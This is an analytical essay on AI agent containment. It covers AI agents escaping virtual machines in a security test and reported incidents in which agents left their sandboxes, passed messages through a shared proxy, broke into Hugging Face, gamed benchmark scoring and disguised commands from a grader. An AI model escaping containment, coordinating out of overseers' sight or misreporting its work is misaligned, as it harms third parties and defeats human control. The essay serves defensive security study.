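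SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test* reports that three of the four flaws were zero-days and the other was a KVM flaw whose fix hadn't reached Debian's kernel. CyberInsider places one flaw in QEMU, two in KVM's handling of page tables and one in libslirp's handling of network packets. The QEMU flaw exposed memory that the guest shouldn't have been able to reach. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), QEMU maintainer Paolo Bonzini said that the feature involved was needed only for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 and should be retired. The floppy controller behind VENOM was also old code that few people needed.

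These three attacks are strong evidence that an AI agent can find new flaws and use them to break a virtual machine boundary. In 2021, Felix Wilhelm needed several weeks to turn one KVM flaw into a full escape. Twelve hours for three attacks is very fast next to that, though the comparison isn't exact, because Wilhelm avoided flaws in QEMU and the agent could use them.

### Weaknesses of the Trail of Bits test

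Dinaburg started the agent on the host and gave it remote access to the virtual machine. This kept the agent running when its attacks crashed the guest, but it also gave the agent information that one confined to the guest normally wouldn't have. The agent could check the host's software versions and settings directly, and it found that Dinaburg had switched off the kernel's defences against processor flaws. A confined agent would have had to infer much of this or build an exploit that worked on several versions. It would also have stopped working each time the host froze, and a person who hadn't asked for the attack might not have restarted it.

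Because the agent started on the host, it could also have cheated by reading the file without using the virtual machine. Dinaburg accepted this risk because a human could inspect the final exploit. Switching off the processor defences probably mattered less. The agent tried to take advantage of this but failed, and the final chain consisted of ordinary software flaws.

Outdated software on the host helped in all three attacks. The first two relied entirely on flaws that developers had already fixed, and one of the four steps in the third did too. The host in the third attack was only as current as Debian 12's kernel allowed, though some accounts describe it as fully patched. A newer kernel would have broken that chain, but it might not have stopped the agent, which had found other flaws in QEMU and libslirp that it didn't need.

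Dinaburg tested one model on one computer and didn't report how often each exploit worked when repeated. The test shows that such escapes are possible, but operators can't use it to estimate how often an escape would succeed on their own machines.

### Firecracker and newer models

The agent in Dinaburg's test escaped from every environment except Firecracker, according to tl;dr sec's *VMs won't contain Cyber-capable Agents, AWS AI Security Analyst, Decompilers vs LLMs*. But it froze the Firecracker host through Linux kernel flaws that developers had already fixed in the newest version. Dinaburg called Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target" but thought the agent might have succeeded with more time.

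The difference makes technical sense because Firecracker replaces QEMU and doesn't use libslirp, so it wouldn't have had the flaws used in the second attack or two of the four used in the third. One failed attempt of unknown length can't show how much stronger Firecracker is, but it is consistent with the idea that removing simulated devices gives attackers fewer ways to escape.

Later models have improved on some of these tests, mostly on known flaws. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than the company's earlier models on ExploitGym2, a new version of the benchmark. Penligent puts the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol at 33.7% on the original ExploitGym. Mythos Preview scored 17.5%, but the two figures can't be compared directly because OpenAI gave its model longer runs.

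OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. According to tl;dr sec's author, who works with OpenAI, it is more than an incremental improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither SandboxEscapeBench's published results nor Dinaburg's test includes the new model. SandboxEscapeBench may not be able to measure much further progress, because Mythos Preview already escapes in 84% of runs and crashes the sandbox in the rest.

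## Incidents in which AI agents left their sandboxes

The models in SandboxEscapeBench and in Dinaburg's test were told to escape. Between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI left their sandboxes without being told to. They reached the internet and took over part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They crossed several boundaries through previously unknown flaws, and others through bad settings and an unpatched kernel. OpenAI's account describes no escape through a hypervisor.

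### One program between the agents and the internet

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it gave each agent a container for training tasks and tests. The containers in the July tests ran inside virtual machines and had no direct internet access. But agents often need to install software, so they could reach Artifactory, a package proxy made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy, which fetched packages from the internet and stored them. Some other containers could also use a web cache, which fetched pages under central rules.

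Artifactory therefore had to keep the agents off the internet and, because they all used it, stop them from passing each other messages. JFrog doesn't seem to have designed it for the second purpose. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) note in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Artifactory doesn't isolate its users' activity. They investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and had access to more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts.

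### Warnings in May and June

On 12 May, an agent whose training task depended on a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, using the proxy as a message board. They could do this without an exploit because OpenAI had given many containers the same Artifactory credential.

On 26 May, agents reached the internet through Artifactory by exploiting a request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker make a server open connections on the attacker's behalf. OpenAI doesn't say whether the flaw was already public. The same day, agents in another research workload used the web cache to write to Hugging Face with access tokens that users had accidentally published. They then built their own relay to the internet on Hugging Face. The cache was working, but its rules allowed more than reading web pages, which is probably all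 most tasks needed.

A month later, agents working on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which models write exploits for known flaws, combined the shared credential with a new flaw in how Artifactory renewed access tokens. This gave them administrator access, which they used over the next week to run commands on Artifactory. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

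Responders discovered that the agents had become administrators only after the agents' traffic took Artifactory down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the proxy, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

### The July break-outs

The agents got back online through a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. They also rebuilt the message board, although the shared credential was gone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent could still create folders in Artifactory without logging in, and agents wrote their messages in the folder names. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging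 Face.

On 9 July, two agents separately gained root access in the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. OpenAI doesn't identify the flaw or setting that let them out of the container. This omission is serious because a new kernel flaw would be much worse for other operators than a badly configured container. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet from the virtual machine. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt even though the agent had full control of the machine, but the agent got around them by going through Artifactory.

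In another attack that began the same day, an agent targeted other containers. It used a new flaw in Artifactory to replace a trusted container image with one it controlled, so that the next container to start from that image would run the agent's code. The replacement worked, but OpenAI found no evidence that any container loaded the image. On 13 July, agents used another new flaw to run code inside Artifactory and steal its key for signing administrator credentials.

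The clearest container escape came on 19 July. Agents running code in an Artifactory container noticed that the host server's Linux kernel had a publicly known flaw. They downloaded a published exploit, adapted it to the server and gained root there. Agents also became administrators of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. OpenAI calls the kernel flaw "recent", so the server may have been unpatched for only a short time.

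On the same day, agents from a different internal model found a copy of the signing key that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory anyone could read. They used it to make themselves administrators again. Blocking the flaw that first exposed the key would not have stopped them.

### Inside Hugging Face

Agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them with ExploitGym. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working credentials in a public dataset there and shared them on the message board. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets. Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets automatically, and new flaws in the processing software exposed the servers' own credentials and then let the agents run commands.

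From there, the agents relied mostly on stolen credentials and on permissions the processing servers already had. They used Kubernetes permissions to enter a privileged container and gain root on its host machine, much as the attackers had done in the 2025 cryptocurrency theft. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one container to having administrator or host-level access in several clusters. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

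Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July (InfoQ, 2026). Most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026), but that gives a defender little protection, since the agents could try so many routes and tell each other which ones worked. For example, Kubernetes denied one GPT-5.6 Sol agent's requests to list the cluster's contents and read its secrets, but agents on other servers obtained secrets.

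Some of Hugging Face's boundaries held. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and says the company checked its published software and found it clean. Agents changed a private code repository and proposed the change for inclusion, but it never reached production.

### Root inside Modal

The agents launched part of the attack from Modal, a cloud platform where a customer was running an application for CyberGym, a related benchmark. The application didn't require a login. On 9 July, agents exploited it to gain root inside the customer's container, which they then used to relay traffic and run code for several days.

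Press reports disagreed about whether this was a breach of Modal. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*, reported that Modal's chief technology officer had confirmed that a Modal account was compromised. Fortune carried a correction from Hugging Face, which said that the agents had not hacked Modal itself and that a customer had left an application unsecured. Modal told OpenAI that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". These statements are compatible because the agents compromised the customer's application without breaching the boundary around the container.

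OpenAI doesn't say whether gVisor or a virtual machine, the two kinds of isolation Modal uses, surrounded this container, so the outcome can't be credited to either. It also isn't clear that the agents tried to break through the isolation. The container already gave them root and an internet connection, and none of the uses OpenAI lists was an attack on the host. Modal's statement is good evidence that other customers were safe on this occasion, but much weaker evidence of how well the platform would withstand an agent trying to escape.

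### Smaller breaches in training

OpenAI found other cases when it reviewed the training of the model behind most of the attack. One agent had to edit a post on a local website to show a particular time, but the site had no control for setting the time. The agent discovered that its browser ran as root, used this to gain root for itself and changed the time directly. Running the browser as root was a misconfiguration, since a browser doesn't need root to edit a post.

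Another agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a previously unknown flaw in the testing interface, used it to copy the original, and submitted the copy. Both agents received a reward for succeeding, so training made similar behaviour more likely.

The day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, it reported pausing access to another internal model, which had got around internal controls in similar but less serious ways.

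### Was it all misconfiguration?

The main boundaries failed for different reasons.

| Boundary | Outcome | Class of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Between one agent and another | Failed from May | Misconfiguration (shared credential, then access without a login) |
| Sandbox to internet through the proxy, May | Failed | Request forgery, not stated whether new |
| Proxy user to proxy administrator, June | Failed | New flaw, combined with the shared credential |
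| Sandbox to internet through the proxy, July | Failed | New flaw |
| Container to its parent virtual machine | Failed | Not disclosed |
| Virtual machine directly to the internet | Held | None |
| Proxy's container to the server beneath | Failed | Known kernel flaw, unpatched |
| Hugging Face's dataset processing | Failed | New flaws |
| Hugging Face's containers to its clusters | Failed | Excessive permissions and stolen credentials |
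| Modal's container to the platform | Held | None |

Some of these failures came from software flaws rather than misconfiguration. OpenAI describes at least four new flaws in Artifactory and two in Hugging Face's software. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) offers some outside support, pointing out that the release notes for a new version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with eight CVEs. JFrog's recommended settings could not have guaranteed protection against flaws that JFrog didn't know about.

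In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) blames the design, which let every supposedly isolated agent reach one shared service with network access. Browser makers plan for attackers eventually taking over a renderer, whereas OpenAI had no second barrier behind the proxy. Horatau is right that a better design would have made the new flaws far less useful, but seems to overstate the contrast between an operational failure and an AI capability. The agents still had to find and combine those flaws, which few human intruders could have done so quickly.

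### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attempting cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure their full abilities. The agents also lacked the instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. In a later test, the company's usual ChatGPT set-up reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. An unreleased research model, trained to be unusually persistent, did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

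Many of the agents also had tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they got the answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

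Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and left, and others tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers but did so after another posted "GO".

These circumstances make the incident a poor guide to how often ordinary agents will attack their sandboxes. They matter much less for judging how strong the boundaries are, because filtering a model's requests doesn't fix flaws in a kernel or a proxy. An attacker could also run a model without filters by stealing this model's weights or using an open model of similar ability.

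### Missed signals

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. One of its teams noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know what the board was or why it mattered. The company also had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, but wasn't running that software on these tests.

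According to OpenAI, its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident. Agents also tried to mislead the scoring program about what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found that an agent had disguised one command as another in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read, and that the agents wrote openly about the deception in their reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning may therefore catch deception that a log of commands doesn't show, as long as models keep writing about it openly.

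On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, an alert about unusual use of Artifactory's credentials inside OpenAI exposed the agents. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI began requiring every workload in the affected research environment to run in a microVM, and at first blocked all outbound traffic from these workloads. It cut off access to Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from the environment. For the longer term, OpenAI requires virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code, with separate network controls at the sandbox and across the cluster. Neither a workload nor a hijacked service is supposed to be able to change its own network limits.

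Running the agents in microVMs makes the host harder to reach, but that alone wouldn't have prevented the kernel escape of 19 July, which started in the proxy's container. It also wouldn't have stopped the agents from reaching the internet through a flaw in the proxy, since that connection was permitted. Removing the proxy addressed both problems more directly, and the second network layer should help if agents take over another shared service.

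High-risk workloads can still use a cached internet service when a task needs it. This cache gives agents an indirect connection to the outside, and in May other agents used it to set up a relay on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that its sandboxes can still reach.

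## Whether the record against human attackers carries over to AI agents

Most of the record comes from human attackers, who have limited time, usually want money or secrets, and can go to prison. AI agents differ from them in ways that could make escapes more or less common. The evidence from 2026 supports some of these possible effects much better than others.

### Where an agent has the advantage

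The best-supported reason to doubt that the record carries over is that agents reduce the labour an attack takes. In the Trail of Bits test, an agent did in hours the kind of work that once took a skilled researcher weeks. Boundaries that held because few people had the skill and patience to attack them are now much less secure.

Keeping the strongest models from the public doesn't prevent AI-assisted escapes from virtual machines. *Watching GLM 5.2 Escape QEMU* (Provos, 2026) describes an automated search for flaws in which GLM 5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, filled every role. The search found memory-access flaws in QEMU's simulated devices, including EDU, which is meant for teaching people to write drivers. Production machines have little reason to include EDU, so this escape is better evidence of the model's skill than of danger to cloud customers. In April, human experts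 working with AI models also escaped from QEMU and from UTM, a Mac program built on QEMU, as Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes.

Agents also use published flaws more thoroughly than most people do. A human attacker has to notice a fix, understand it and write an exploit, and only some targets are worth that effort. The Trail of Bits agent escaped the second time through libslirp, a library Artem Dinaburg had never heard of.

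Sakkinen, a Linux kernel developer, worries less about agents' intelligence than about how quickly they react to their surroundings, and concludes that a sandbox for them must have no race conditions. But human attackers' exploits also run at machine speed, so an agent's advantage is probably that it can adjust a failed exploit more quickly.

The risk of punishment or of losing a valuable exploit probably deters people more than agents. A person takes both risks each time they use a hypervisor escape. OpenAI's agents used new flaws against Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test was scored. The lack of confirmed escapes between cloud customers may partly reflect human restraint, so it is less reassuring about agents. A misaligned agent that wanted to stay hidden might show some restraint too.

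An agent starts inside the boundary, but so do human attackers in browser contests and Google's kvmCTF, and anyone can rent a cloud virtual machine. This starting position matters more for containers on a company's own servers, because human intruders had to break into those first, and many then had no reason to go further.

### Where the operator has the advantage

A browser has to open every website and a cloud company has to run whatever its customers bring, but the operator of an agent can choose the hardware, remove devices the task doesn't need and cut off the network. A commenter on Schneier on Security doubted that the Trail of Bits agent would have had much success without outside research. That is plausible, since the agent downloaded source code and research papers, but nobody has published a comparison.

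Operators don't always get these choices right. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by other companies and gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, a configuration error had exposed the systems, and the model mistook them for part of the exercise.

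The operator can also record everything an agent does and switch it off, which no victim of a human attacker can do. This helps only if someone reads the records and acts on them, as OpenAI's missed warnings showed. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe agents as still incompetent at hiding their traces, which makes this job easier for now but may not last.

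Most agents don't try to escape. The nearest thing to a measured rate comes from AISI, which ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope, in 10 of the runs (8%), and that Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and pressured the maintainer, who rejected the code. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, so the rate for ordinary products should be lower.

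None of those actions was an escape. Bhushan (2026) points out in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that the sandbox worked as designed but let the agents do more than AISI had intended. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey, cites a study that measured harmless actions nobody had asked for, rather than escape attempts. Under realistic instructions, agents took such actions in up to 17.1% of cases.

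A hard task can be enough to make an agent attack its sandbox, even if the agent has no desire for freedom. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) describes an exercise at the security startup Armadin in which an agent had to find a hidden piece of text. The agent tried to break out of its virtual machine because it reasoned that the text might be stored on the system outside. Even if only one task in 10,000 led to an attempt, a company that ran a million tasks a month would face 100 attempts monthly. An average rate for ordinary agents would also be a poor guide to a misaligned one, which might try at every opportunity.

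The last argument for the operator is that defenders can use the same models. Defenders have the source code and can search it for flaws before release, and a program that stops changing has a finite number of them. Wasmtime's developers had some success this way, although their AI search missed at least one escape. But most software keeps changing, and a fix protects only the machines that receive it.

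### How much repeated attempts matter

An unreliable exploit can still be dangerous if the agent can keep trying. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, that chance passes 50% at 69 tries and reaches about 95% at 300.

This assumes that every deployment has a flaw the agent can reach. If only one in five does, 300 tries succeed in 95% of those deployments and in none of the others, for an overall success rate of 0.2 × 0.95, or about 19%. More tries cannot raise the rate above 20%, because the other deployments have no flaw the agent can reach.

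The difference matters when reading test results, because the same success rate on the first try can lead to very different results later.

| Deployments with a reachable flaw | Chance per try where there is a flaw | Overall success on the first try | Overall success after 300 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 1% | 95% |
| One in five | 1% | 0.2% | 19% |
| One in five | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| One in a hundred | 100% | 1% | 1% |

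A researcher who tried once on each of many hosts and escaped from 1% of them couldn't tell whether more tries on the same hosts would raise that to 95%, raise it to 20% or leave it unchanged. That would take many tries on each of many differently configured hosts, and no published test of AI agents has done this for virtual machines. SandboxEscapeBench repeats each task, but its designers planted a weakness in every task, and that design makes its results resemble the table's first row.

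Real attempts aren't independent. An agent that learns from a failure has a better chance next time, while one that keeps misunderstanding a defence may fail 300 times for the same reason. Hosts that run identical software tend to share vulnerabilities. If agents on such hosts can share notes, as OpenAI's agents did, the first success may lead to the compromise of all the hosts.

Crashes help the operator if the first one ends the agent's run for good. If each try has a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of crashing the machine, the agent's chance of escaping before it causes a crash is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%, even with unlimited tries. If the operator has many machines, a crash on any of them has to end the runs on all of them. If the operator instead stops the run on each of 100 independent hosts only after that host's first crash, at least one escape is almost certain.

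Dinaburg instead restarted the host after every crash so that the test could continue. Automatic restarts on a commercial server would likewise let an agent keep trying. But stopping at the first crash offers little protection against an agent whose exploits usually work, as Claude Mythos Preview's did in SandboxEscapeBench.

### Which boundaries the human record describes well

The record against human attackers is the best guide to AI agents in the case of browsers, because spyware companies and governments have already spent years and millions of dollars attacking browsers. AI agents may make such attacks cheaper and more common, but an agent would still have to get through the same layers of defense.

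The pessimistic argument fits language-level sandboxes and ordinary containers. Researchers find usable flaws in both so often that a persistent agent has a good chance of finding one, and the best models already reliably exploit weaknesses planted in containers. Full-featured virtual machines are now closer to containers in security than their history suggests, because few people had the skill to attack QEMU and KVM, and agents have removed part of that obstacle.

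gVisor, microVMs and seL4 fit the optimistic argument better. Their designers removed much of the code in which flaws occur, so more deployments should have no flaw for the agent to reach, and retries there are wasted. This is a reasonable inference from the designs, but few agents have put it to the test.

The record against human attackers is hardest to apply to agents when the attack uses processor side channels. Human criminals have probably ignored these attacks because they are slow and tedious, which wouldn't deter an agent. But there is little evidence so far that agents can carry them out, and the Trail of Bits agent couldn't get its own processor attack to work reliably.

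### The debate in 2026

Trail of Bits takes the firmest position among security companies. Dinaburg wrote that operators can no longer assume "a mere VM" will contain a sufficiently advanced agent and should treat such an agent as an advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for a skilled intruder who keeps working on one target. Dinaburg had long believed that the software and connections a VM shares with its host weren't enough to allow an escape.

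Bruce Schneier quoted the conclusion on Schneier on Security in September and wrote that using a virtual machine to contain an agent "won't work." His claim fits the ordinary QEMU machine in the test, but it is too broad, because the same agent failed to escape from Firecracker, which is also a virtual machine monitor.

Some of Schneier's readers accepted Dinaburg's result but blamed the choice of boundary. One argued that laboratories can contain advanced agents for experiments but have used the wrong tools. Another wrote that virtual machines began as a way to run several trusted systems on one computer, and that anyone who wants real isolation should use a separate computer.

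Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, is more concerned with what agents can do without escaping. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, which are malicious instructions that make an agent copy them to other agents. OpenAI's agents had already left each other instructions in a shared package store, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Green calls these behaviors "the two halves of a worm" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The same thing could happen through email, Slack or shared documents among personal agents that belong to different people.

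Green had seen no such worm in the wild. But the danger doesn't depend on a flaw in any sandbox, so stronger virtual machines wouldn't remove it. Green also notes that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS to contact a remote chatbot. Such a connection doesn't require escaping a container or virtual machine either.

Defenders of sandboxing answer that these sandboxes were badly designed. In *deepy's shortform*, deepy argues that escaping both gVisor and a hypervisor such as KVM would be much harder for an agent than finding a bug in a proxy, so operators should use both layers and remove internet access. deepy still worries that agents could coordinate through internal services, but thinks making those services read-only would prevent most of this. This is a good answer for a laboratory, but it doesn't help someone whose personal agent has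 to read and send email.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body, says a sandbox controls whether an agent can reach a resource, while other rules have to control what the agent may do with it. CoSAI gives the example of an agent for gym bookings. Its permissions specified which part of the booking system it could call but not whose reservations it could change, a mistake no hypervisor could have prevented.

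*The Sandboxing Manifesto* defends the idea of a sandbox but not most products sold as sandboxes. It argues that a sandbox should be a claim precise enough to be proved wrong, so that users have to trust a specification and not the agent. That would improve on vague promises of isolation, but someone has to check whether the software meets the specification, and only seL4 comes with a proof for most of its kernel. Users of other systems depend on testing, and the *Balkanization* survey found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark.

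Many security practitioners think the laboratories neglected basic precautions and then exaggerated the danger. One, Antani, told Axios that the laboratories' "fear-mongering" was causing "a collective eye roll". Experts interviewed for Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) also blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Such weaknesses explain much of what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, but they are a less convincing explanation for the Trail of Bits test, where the agent's last escape used three flaws that nobody could have patched in advance.

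Kapoor and Narayanan think that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem that needs investment. This middle position fits the evidence well. They also admit they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

*Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by October much of the industry was looking for controls beyond the sandbox. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for contained systems "whose behavior we can observe, limits we can test". In practice, the two camps recommend similar things, since Dinaburg's advice to use Firecracker and restrict the network is still advice to build a better sandbox.

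### What this means for four kinds of deployment

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The company thinks better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible damage has grown. Its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. No operator can calculate the chance that an agent will escape a particular machine, so limiting the damage is often more dependable than trying to make failure less likely.

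A container on a developer's laptop protects mainly against accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. On Linux the container shares the host's kernel, while Docker on a Mac or Windows machine runs containers inside a virtual machine, which makes a kernel exploit less useful. But on all of these systems, developers usually share their project folder with the container, so an agent could still use the route Pillar Security found and write files there that a trusted program later runs. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) raises the same problem for school devices.

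The tools that run coding agents add their own flaws. The *Balkanization* survey describes two in Claude Code, both of which Anthropic has fixed. One could let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust it, and the other could leak the user's keys at the same stage. At Pwn2Own Berlin, contestants broke OpenAI's Codex with a single bug and Cursor in two separate entries. Lists of forbidden commands are also poor protection. Researchers tested 1,709 such lists and could bypass between 69% and 98.6% of them, depending on the method.

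Sakkinen recommends starting with a simple tool that controls access to individual files in the user's home directory, then wrapping it in further isolation. A developer should also keep passwords and cloud keys out of the container and read what the agent writes before any program outside the container runs it. Public exploits, contests and tests of several models together provide strong evidence that a capable agent could get out of a typical laptop container.

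A patched virtual machine is much better, but a capable agent given many hours may still escape from a full-featured one. The evidence for this is moderately strong. Three separate groups used AI models to escape from QEMU in 2026, and Hyunwoo Kim published three escapes from KVM. None of this evidence gives a success rate, and the host in the best-documented test lacked some available fixes.

Patching also has to go beyond security notices. QEMU's developers, for example, say they won't treat certain bugs involving nested virtualisation and directly assigned devices as security flaws, even though a guest may be able to affect the QEMU process on the host. An operator who installs only fixes labelled as security updates could miss the fixes for these bugs. According to CyberInsider, Trail of Bits recommends installing the newest fixes quickly, removing unneeded features and peripherals, keeping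 runs short and giving each task a fresh environment. Short runs limit an agent's retries, and a fresh environment removes anything an earlier agent left behind. Operators should also turn off nested virtualisation unless a task needs it.

A microVM without network access is the best of the four for running large numbers of untrusted tasks. It exposes little code to attack, and it removes the kind of network connection, open by design or by mistake, that agents used at OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic. The agent can still use an AI model if the program that calls the model runs outside the microVM and sends only commands into it. That program can be attacked through the text it reads back from the microVM, so it should run on a different host and be unable to execute commands on the microVM's host.

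The evidence for this arrangement is encouraging but limited. Nobody has published an escape from Firecracker, but the Trail of Bits agent did freeze its host, so that host shouldn't run anything that has to stay available. Nobody has published a test of a strong agent against a microVM with no network.

Every escape from a container or virtual machine has depended on a shared kernel, hypervisor, processor or memory. A separate physical machine removes that sharing, so an agent that gains full control of it still has no direct way to read the operator's other computers. The evidence for this comes more from the design than from tests, but it is strong for attacks that depend on shared components.

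The network then becomes the main boundary. Axios describes a test in which a misconfigured firewall let an agent leave the network it was supposed to attack and start scanning other systems. Giving the machine its own mobile connection would keep the agent off the office network but still give it access to the whole internet. A machine with no connection is safer, but someone still has to move the results to another computer, and a file opened or run there can carry an attack. Before reusing the machine for sensitive work, the operator should also consider its firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware, because malicious code there can survive reinstalling the operating system.
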